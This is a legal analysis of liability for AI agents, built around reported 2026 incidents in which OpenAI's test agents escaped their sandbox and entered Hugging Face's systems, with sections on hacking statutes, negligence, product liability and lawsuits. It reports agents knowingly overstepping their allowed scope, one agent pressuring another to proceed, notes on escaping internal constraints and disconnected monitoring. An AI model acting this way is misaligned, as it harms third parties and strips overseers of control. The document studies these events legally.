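People who think OpenAI could face charges often cite *United States v. Morris*. The security writer Bruce Schneier has compared OpenAI's case with it, and Cohen and colleagues rely on the conviction to show that a person can be guilty of what software does "without further direction from its creator". The facts are similar. Morris was a graduate student at Cornell who wanted to show how weak network security was. In November 1988 he released a worm that he had designed to spread between computers without interfering with their normal use. To avoid overloading a machine, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that administrators would defeat it by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had it install another one time in seven regardless. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. Computers at universities,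 military sites and research centres crashed or stopped responding. Morris tried to send instructions for killing the worm, but the network was too clogged for them to get through in time.

A jury convicted Morris under an earlier version of the CFAA, which punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole phrase, so the government had to prove that he meant to cause the loss. In 1991 the Second Circuit held that the word applied only to the access, partly because of the grammar and partly because Congress had removed a second mental requirement from the damage part of the offence. Clause (a)(5)(C) now works in much the same way.

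*Morris* therefore rules out two defences that an AI company might want to use. The first is that the company meant no harm, since Morris didn't either. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he strongly believes there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but malice is not an element of these offences. The second is that nobody picked the individual computers. Morris had no list of victims either, and his worm selected its targets automatically.

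But Morris released the worm on the internet so that it would enter computers where he had no account, and he misjudged how much trouble it would cause. OpenAI wrongly believed there would be no unauthorized access at all. Its case would resemble his more closely if Morris had been studying the worm on a closed network and it had escaped through a connection he thought he had secured. The Second Circuit's reasoning would not support convicting him then, because the court still required intentional access and declined only to require intent to cause damage as well.

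Cohen and colleagues' other example has the same weakness. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let a CFAA claim proceed against Porsche, which had sent a software update to its customers' cars and unintentionally caused damage. Porsche was wrong about what the update would do, but it meant to send it to the cars.

The basement comparison would be less favourable to OpenAI if Morris's worm had already escaped onto the university network once, and he had fixed the hole he knew about and restarted the worm two days later. Most people would judge him more harshly for the second escape, and a prosecutor would want to know how sure he had been that the fix would work.

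### What OpenAI's staff knew

In American criminal law, a person is usually considered to know that their conduct will cause a result if they are practically certain that it will, and some judges treat that knowledge as equivalent to intent. This is the most promising way to use OpenAI's warnings to establish the intent the CFAA requires. The argument would be that by 7 July the company knew its agents would leave the sandbox and ran them anyway.

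OpenAI had reasons to expect its agents to misbehave. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that the paper introducing ExploitGym, published on 11 May, had co-authors from OpenAI and reported agents looking for weaknesses beyond the ones they were supposed to exploit. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 captured 210 answers in those trials, but only 120 counted, because it had obtained the other 90 through other flaws. This is good evidence that agents ignore the intended route, but weaker evidence that they will attack another company, because exploiting the wrong flaw in a test program is a much smaller step than leaving the test.

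The warnings from inside OpenAI were more specific. Axios reported them in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports an allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were running amok. OpenAI says the knowledge was scattered across the company. By its account, one team had seen an agent reach the internet in late May, and on-call staff had seen agents using an internal service to get around the network in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of either. Scattered knowledge is not a complete defence. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what a bank's different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Courts have been much less willing to combine different employees' states of mind into an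 intention that no single employee had.

Even if everything known within the company is combined, it would have known only that agents had broken out before and might do so again. It had also spent two days closing the routes it had found. That looks like recklessness or negligence, depending on how good the repairs seemed at the time. It does not amount to practical certainty that the agents would enter somebody else's servers. The on-call advice of 27 June to let the run continue is harder to defend, but the agents in that run had taken over OpenAI's own service, so the takeover was still evidence of a danger to OpenAI.

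*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, who thinks only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its model could behave that way. After a second, third or fourth incident, he thinks a further one would probably be at least "knowing". The order of events limits how far this applies to 2026. Anthropic found its incidents by going through old records, and the RubyGems attack came two months before the one on Hugging Face, so several of the incidents that came to light later had happened before any public warning. Kajunju's argument is stronger against a laboratory that starts a similar test today with a similar sandbox. Even then, it shows only that the laboratory knows what such models *can* do. A car manufacturer likewise knows that some of its cars will hit pedestrians, but does not intend any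 of the collisions.

### Attributing an agent's intent to the company

The agents' own output is another place to look for intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the OpenAI incident would make them read like an indictment that contained the defendant's confession.

If an employee had written what these agents wrote, a prosecutor would have little trouble proving that the employee knew the entry was unauthorised and meant to make it. The models write out their reasoning as they work on a task, and OpenAI has published extracts. In one, an agent noted that using Hugging Face was potentially outside the intended scope, added "This is arguably unauthorized", and then mentioned the goal of finding a solution. Another agent wrote that the instructions covered the test target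 and not Hugging Face. It paused until a third agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint against OpenAI also cites an independent report by the research group METR, which found that agents had described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical".

Replacing the words also adds a human being with a state of mind, which the original reports did not contain. A company can commit a crime of intent because the law attributes to it the intent of an employee who acts within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out that corporate guilt therefore depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, and that software does not have intent in the conventional criminal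 sense. Ohm's comparison shows what is missing from the case against OpenAI, but it doesn't by itself give a court a reason to treat a model as an employee.

The legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay have considered whether the law could attribute intent to software. To find OpenAI guilty on that basis, a court would have to accept that the agent intended to enter Hugging Face's servers and that this intent belonged to OpenAI. The first claim has some basis, because juries already infer human intent from what people do and write. An agent that searches for a company's data, records that access is probably unauthorised and then obtains the data has left much the same evidence as a person would. One weakness in this argument is that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect the computation that produced its actions, which makes it weaker evidence than a confession. Another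 is that hundreds of agents were involved, and some generated objections while others carried on.

The second step is harder to justify in a criminal case. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies", since none of them had told an agent to enter another network. Courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and a judge who ruled that software's intent counts as its owner's would be adding a great deal to the law without Congress. Such a rule would also make the analyst in case 3 guilty of hacking because of reasoning she never saw.

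Even if a court took both steps, the result would depend on the clause. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. On that evidence, the agent's intent would satisfy (a)(2), which covers entering a computer and obtaining information, but probably not (a)(5)(A), which requires intent to cause damage.

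### Whether prosecutors would bring a case

Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today." Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Ryan Calo also doubt that the companies are criminally liable. Calo had worried since 2015 that prosecutors would find nobody who intended this sort of harm. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, is more open to the idea. He told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of one, but he did not explain how the department would prove intentional access.

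The Justice Department's policy on charging CFAA cases makes a prosecution even less likely. Johnson reports that prosecutors need evidence that the defendant knew, when acting, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have known until 20 July. A prosecutor could argue that the relevant conduct was restarting the tests on 7 July, but the agents had not yet accessed the systems then. The policy is an internal instruction that the department can change, and it does not bind a company that brings a civil claim.

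However, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, encourages prosecution. Cohen and colleagues report that it directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", including by using AI agents to access data unlawfully. They advise companies to record why they reduced a model's safeguards, what containment they relied on, and who approved the decision. That is sensible, but the order only sets prosecutors' priorities. It cannot remove an element of the offence, and its wording fits a criminal who directs an agent at a victim better than a laboratory that loses control of its agent.

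Senior officials have been cautious about going further. Tucker reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress the bureau should go after people who create models to commit crimes, but should not punish those who lawfully built something that a criminal then altered. Neither case covers OpenAI's situation, since no criminal altered anything. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that there were no criminal charges by 13 October, and that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Bailey is unsure that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

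The bill would have to specify what an operator must have done wrong. If it still required intentional access and only named a new class of defendant, it would not cover the Hugging Face incident. If it dropped that requirement, an analyst who had taken every reasonable precaution could become a criminal when her agent logged in to the wrong server. Mishcon de Reya's suggestion falls between these options, because it would punish the careless release itself. At the Senate hearing, Hawley argued for liability by saying that "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), which is closer to a rule of compensation than to criminal law.

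### LASST v. OpenAI

The day before that hearing, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under the CDAFA. That law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI took or used Hugging Face's data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems.

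The California statute suits these facts better than the CFAA. It requires a person to act "knowingly", which is a lower standard than "intentionally" because a person can know that something will happen without wanting it to. It also covers causing access, not just accessing. In the Perplexity case the Ninth Circuit applied those words to the user, but here OpenAI was the user.

LASST still has to prove knowledge. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges both that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. The first allegation requires the court to accept something like Ohm's substitution. LASST also invokes section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused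 the harm autonomously. But removing that defence does not by itself prove OpenAI's knowledge, which is an element of the claim.

The second version depends on the events of May to July. The on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June may come closest to wilful blindness, if they realised what the agents might do next and preferred not to find out. But they had investigated the alert, and after the July outage OpenAI investigated again and closed the routes it found. Investigating a problem but underestimating it is careless at worst. Internal messages could change this conclusion, and LASST will be able to demand them if the case continues long enough.

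LASST may not get that far, because it did not own the computers. The CDAFA gives a right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, here Hugging Face. LASST has instead used California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice that breaks another law if the plaintiff itself has lost money or property. LASST's claimed loss is dozens of hours of staff time diverted from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association, which had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The association's expenses had to be separate from the cost of preparing a lawsuit, and OpenAI will probably question how much of LASST's work meets that requirement.

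Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that the group stepped in because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing, which he attributed to "structural reasons". Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement in July, before it knew who was responsible, but it has since chosen not to sue.

LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing such access, directly or through agents it develops or uses. Breaking the order would be contempt of court, which would give OpenAI another reason to be careful. But the order contains the word "knowingly", so the parties could have the same argument again after another accidental break-in.

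OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the Hugging Face incident serious and the lawsuit "completely without merit". When Bot Mutiny reported on the case on 3 October, the court had not ruled on whether LASST could bring it. California's Attorney General has since sued OpenAI over the same attack (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*), so a court may rule on OpenAI's responsibility even if LASST is not allowed to bring its case.

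## Negligence, product liability and the bar on blaming the AI

If a hacking claim fails for lack of intent, the server's owner can still sue for negligence. Under premise A3, fault-based responsibility requires control, foresight or intent. Negligence is a kind of fault, but it covers people who failed to foresee harm they should have foreseen. Product liability often depends on whether the product was safe enough, regardless of fault.

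The California Legislature's *AB 316*, an analysis of a bill on AI, lists four things a plaintiff must prove in negligence: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused an injury, and damage resulted. In cases 3 and 4, where an agent logs in to a stranger's server, the server's owner can prove duty and breach more easily than damage.

### Duty and breach

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. They owe this care even to strangers, as drivers do to pedestrians. The analyst in case 3 started an agent that could reach other people's computers, and the developer sold it to her for security work. A court would probably hold that both owed some care to the owners of those computers. The developer's duty is clearer in case 4, because its own staff ran the agent.

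Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for breach as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or B < P × L. Suppose the laboratory in case 4 could spend $5,000 on a firewall that lets the agent reach only the router. Without the firewall, there is a one-in-fifty chance of an intrusion costing somebody $1 million. The expected loss of $20,000 exceeds the cost of the firewall, so leaving it out is careless. If a separate building would cost another $5 million and remove a remaining one-in-ten-thousand risk of the same loss, the expected loss is only $100, and the laboratory can reasonably do without the building.

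Juries rarely get such precise figures, but they weigh the same things. Switching off a model's usual refusals for a test is not necessarily careless, since the laboratory may need to know what the model can do. But it raises the probability of harm, so a careful laboratory would strengthen the containment at the same time.

In case 3, the court would compare the analyst with a reasonably careful security tester. If the manual told her to restrict the agent to the router's address and she didn't, she was probably careless. If she followed the manual and the agent went beyond that address anyway, the court would look more closely at the developer, which chose the default settings and decided whether the agent must ask before using a password that nobody gave it.

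A laboratory may also point out that its rivals take the same precautions. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many leading companies restrain the models they test mostly by having other AI systems watch them or by putting instructions in the prompt. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still found the owner liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

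### Causation and damage

Negligence requires showing that the missing precaution would have made a difference. That is easy to show in case 3 if a simple firewall rule would have blocked the login. It is harder with agents like OpenAI's, which found ways around several network limits. OpenAI could argue that a better sandbox would have failed too, but if the company believed no sandbox could contain these agents, it had a strong reason not to run them near the internet.

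The owner will probably have the most difficulty showing a kind of damage that negligence law covers. The agent copied some files. The owner has to pay investigators, change passwords and perhaps compensate customers, but nobody is hurt and every machine still works. The loss is purely financial, and people usually can't recover that kind of loss in negligence unless the two sides had some special relationship.

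The California Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019, after a leak at an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes. Local businesses lost their customers and sued the gas company. The court rejected their claims, although the losses were real and easy to foresee, because it saw no sensible way to limit who could sue. If a shop could sue for lost trade, so could its suppliers and their suppliers.

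The server's owner can reply that its case differs from those of the shops because the agent entered the owner's computer and took the owner's data. The distinction is reasonable, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose, and copying leaves the original intact. An older claim, trespass to goods, has a similar limit. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff through the company's computers. The California Supreme Court ruled for him because the emails had neither damaged the system nor impaired how it worked. An agent that crashes the server or deletes files therefore gives the server's owner a much better claim than one that only reads the files.

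The owner may therefore prove that the developer was careless and still recover nothing. This is a kind of responsibility gap, but it has little to do with the agent's autonomy, because the same rule would protect a careless human tester who copied the same files.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state can avoid the problem of damage by seeking penalties and court orders instead of compensation. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance.

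Bonta's account of the Hugging Face attack uses a version of the tool argument against the toolmaker. He describes the models as "complex software", dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction, and calls the episode "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models do not behave predictably and may take destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task. In his view the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta can consistently call the models unpredictable and the attack foreseeable, since he needs to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable.

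Bonta also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The distinction matters under the hacking statutes, where missing a sign is not a crime. In negligence, either failure is enough if a careful company would have noticed the sign and acted on it. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Bonta also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for. Falling short of its own policy doesn't by itself make a company negligent. But the policy makes it difficult for OpenAI to argue that nobody had thought of the precaution, and it supports the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

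OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI can lose control of an agent without the agent breaking into anyone's computer, so the figure does not mean that there were 80 victims. Bonta says he cannot be more precise because OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

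Bonta is seeking remedies that include an order to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and surrender of any profits. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a small sum for OpenAI. The deception claim could cost far more. In a 1973 case about encyclopedia salesmen, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person the sellers had misled. If a court did the same here and found that a million Californians had been misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

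Bonta can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing that he lost money, a requirement that is the main obstacle for the non-profit LASST. He may have more trouble with the nuisance claim. A public nuisance interferes with a right that a community shares, such as the use of a road or a river. California courts have interpreted this broadly. In 2017 an appeal court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for the inside of houses while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI's position is worse in one respect, because it ran the tests itself, whereas the paint companies were answering for paint that other people had applied. But Hugging Face's servers are private property, and OpenAI can argue that a risk to many separate owners is not a risk to a shared right. Bonta answers that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time.

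OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This is an argument from common practice, and it has the same weakness as the tug owner's. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a fuller statement, in which the company adds that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Those steps cannot show that its precautions in July were reasonable. California's rules of evidence also prevent Bonta from using the new safeguards to prove that the old ones were careless, so that companies are not discouraged from making repairs. The steps could still persuade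 a judge that OpenAI no longer needs a court order.

Other states had reacted earlier. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and those of fourteen other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had been "on notice of the risks". Relying on press reports, they described an agent that left notes explaining how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints, and earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop running such tests until it could show that it could control them. The letter is a demand and not a finding, but after receiving it OpenAI could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over a different matter, ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also alleged unfair practices and a public nuisance in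 its complaint.

### What section 1714.46 removes

Since January 2026, California law has barred OpenAI and other AI companies from arguing in their defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, section 1714.46 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. In case 3, that includes the analyst as well as the developer.

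Legislators acted mostly as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) says there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with this defence, but it describes one who tried. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and called the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02, saying it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

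TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which represent businesses, objected that the bill might stop a defendant from presenting any evidence about how its AI had behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to say that a defendant can still raise "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present evidence that another person or entity was at fault. The table below applies these rules to arguments the developer in case 3 might make.

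| The developer's argument | Likely result under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to log in by itself, so we are not responsible | Barred |
| No careful company would have expected an agent to use that password | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The owner had already put the same files on a public website | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| The analyst switched off the limits we told her to keep | Allowed, as evidence of someone else's fault |
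| The agent's decision was a new and independent cause of the harm | Unclear, but probably barred |

The last argument is difficult because it concerns causation, which defendants may still contest, but it is the same in substance as the first. A court that allowed it would leave the section with almost no effect. The final part of the section lets a defendant blame another "person or entity". A model is legally neither, so a developer probably cannot ask a jury to assign thirty per cent of the fault to the agent.

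Section 1714.46 affects A1 and A2 differently. A developer can no longer win by showing that nobody chose the agent's steps, but it can still try to show that nobody could have foreseen them. The plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim. The statute does not help the server's owner if its only loss is financial.

### When software is a product

A plaintiff who cannot prove carelessness may be able to argue that the agent was a defective product. American courts generally hold a commercial seller strictly liable if a defective product causes physical harm, even to a bystander. They apply this rule to goods but not usually to services or to the ideas in a book, and software can resemble any of the three.

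The most useful older cases involve Jeppesen, which published charts that showed pilots how to approach airports. Its chart for Las Vegas had two diagrams that appeared to be on the same scale but were not, and an airliner crashed there in 1964. The Ninth Circuit treated the chart as a defective product in 1981. Four years later, the same court held Jeppesen liable over a crash in Alaska, even though its chart accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure. Under the reasoning of that second ruling, a developer might not escape liability by blaming its training data.

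In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after picking and eating wild mushrooms with the help of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher because product liability law deals with physical things, and because strict liability for ideas would discourage people from publishing them. It distinguished the chart cases by comparing a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use mechanically, and the mushroom book to a book on how to use a compass. The court added that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also be a product, but it didn't have to decide.

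By this reasoning, the answer in case 2 is much like the mushroom book, because the analyst reads the model's explanation that the limit on password attempts resets and decides whether to believe it. The agent in case 3 is even further from the book than the chart is, and more like an autopilot, because nobody reads its commands before they take effect.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with characters on the company's app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also refused, at that stage, to hold that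 the chatbot's output was protected speech. Her ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, and no appeal court reviewed her reasoning. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle.

In July 2025, however, a divided New York appeal court dismissed claims that social networks had defectively designed the algorithms that showed racist material to the gunman in the 2022 Buffalo shooting. The majority relied on Section 230, which protects platforms that host other people's posts. The developer in case 3 could not easily use that ruling, because no outsider posted the commands its agent ran.

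### What would count as a defect

A defect in a disassembler is usually easy to recognise. The bytes 83 F8 05 are an instruction to compare a number with 5. If IDA Pro displayed a 6, anyone could look up the instruction in the processor's manual and see that IDA was wrong. If an analyst relied on that display to check the dose limit in an insulin pump, and a patient received too much insulin, the patient could identify exactly what was wrong with IDA. Hex-Rays, which makes IDA, might still argue that the analyst should have tested the pump.

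No manual gives the correct next step for an agent that has just found a password, so the owner in case 3 would do better to challenge the design of the whole product than a single output. Under a test that the California Supreme Court adopted in 1978, an injured person has to show that the design caused the harm. The manufacturer, here the developer, must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which helps people who cannot see inside a model.

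Trials could supply the evidence. Suppose an agent strays from its assigned target in 40 of 10,000 test jobs. Another version, which asks permission before using any password it finds, strays in only two and completes nearly as many. The developer would struggle to justify selling the first version. If the second version completed only half the jobs, the comparison would be much closer. The plaintiff wouldn't need to explain why either version behaved as it did.

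Strict liability, though, does not help much with the actual break-ins. It applies to products that a company has put on the market, and in case 4 the developer was testing its own model. Most of the trouble at Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had not released. Case 3 did involve a sale, but American product liability excludes purely financial loss, so the server's owner faces the same obstacle as in negligence.

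### The European Union's new directive

European legislation is about to settle whether software is a product. Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers all software, including AI systems, whether the customer installs a copy or uses it over the internet. IDA Pro and a hosted language model therefore both count as products, and their manufacturers are liable for defects. The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Plain information, such as the text of an e-book, is still not a product, so a version of the mushroom problem remains.

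A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses, whether it can keep learning after its sale, and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Opacity makes these claims hard to prove, and the directive has two ways of dealing with that. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective in some situations:

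- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

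A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control, although member states may remove that defence. This is the closest defence in the directive to A2, but it is narrower because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on whether the company itself was surprised. A developer that can still update a hosted model also keeps it under control for longer than a company that ships a finished program.

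The directive would not help the server's owner in case 3. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used professionally. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves. A company could not claim because an agent copied its files, though a family might have a claim if an agent deleted the photographs on their home server.

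Such a company would have to prove fault under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make that easier. It would have let courts order disclosure and presume a link between a defendant's fault and what its AI system produced. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The remaining European rules therefore give the most protection to consumers who suffer physical harm, but the break-ins of 2026 mostly harmed organisations.

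### Sharing the cost between developer and user

More than one person may be at fault in case 3. American courts usually let a jury divide the fault in percentages. Suppose the intrusion cost the server's owner $400,000, and the owner can get past the rule on financial loss. A California jury might reach a result like this:

| Party | Possible fault | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sold an agent that used any password it found | 50% | $200,000 |
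| Analyst | Gave the agent needless internet access | 20% | $80,000 |
| Router manufacturer | Left the password in the router | 20% | $80,000 |
| Server's owner | Never changed the password | 10% | $40,000 |

The owner bears its own share and can recover $360,000. For financial losses of this kind, California lets it collect the whole amount from any one of the three defendants, who must then seek contributions from the others. The owner would probably pursue the developer, which is likely to have the most money. If the analyst has no money, the other defendants bear her share. A finding that the user was partly to blame may therefore save the developer very little.

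Contracts can move the cost again. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms of service, reads Anthropic's consumer terms as making users fully responsible for the consequences of what Claude does for them. A clause like that can stop a user from recovering her losses from the developer. If it includes an indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses), the developer can also make her repay what it has paid to a third party. But the server's owner never agreed to those terms, so they cannot block the owner's claim.

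The law also limits how far a contract can reduce liability. California courts will not enforce a contract that excuses someone from liability for their own fraud or deliberate injury, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that this includes clauses capping damages for deliberate harm. The European directive goes further and forbids manufacturers to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person by contract.

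Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the limits on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what its agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The company adds that nobody has settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that 93 of the document's 335 pages are about risks. American securities law punishes companies that leave out an important risk, so their lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of, and including one is not an admission of liability. Even so, it would be awkward for a developer to tell investors that agents may cause harm without human intervention and then tell a jury that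 nobody could have expected it.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, discussed how to divide liability between developers and users at a conference in September. He rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own, and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should answer for a result that nobody foresaw. In case 3, a jury could deal with that by assigning the analyst no fault if she had taken every precaution a careful tester would.

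The percentages would matter less in a large enough accident. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given some indemnities with no upper limit and warns of catastrophic losses beyond what insurers could cover. Victims of an accident on that scale could prove every element of their case and still go unpaid.

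## Treating the model as an agent, an employee or an animal

If a model is only a tool, the server's owner in case 3 may have nobody to sue successfully, because the analyst and the developer may both have taken every reasonable precaution. Lawyers have suggested several other comparisons, each of which would apply existing legal rules to models. For example, a legal agent can bind the person it acts for, and the keeper of a tiger must pay the people it injures.

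### Agents and their authority

Suppose a collector asks a dealer to buy a painting for up to $10,000. The dealer is her legal agent and has actual authority to bid that much, so if he wins at $9,000, she owes the seller the money. If he bids $15,000, he has exceeded his authority, but she may still have to pay if she let the seller believe that he could bid freely, which lawyers call apparent authority. Otherwise she owes nothing, and the seller has to pursue the dealer.

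The AI agent in case 3 resembles the dealer who bids too much. The analyst told it to test the router, and she gave the server's owner no reason to think it could log in on her behalf. Unless she was careless in choosing or supervising it, she might owe the owner nothing. The owner could not recover damages from the program either, because it has no money and cannot be sued. In case 4, the developer could make the same argument about its own test agent. Treating the model as a legal agent could therefore leave the victim worse off than treating it as a tool.

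American law avoids this result because only a person can be an agent. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises the common law of agency in its Restatement, which courts often follow. In the 2006 edition, it wrote that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It added that an unexpected malfunction does not change this. This position is very close to T3, so agency law does not provide an alternative to the tool comparison.

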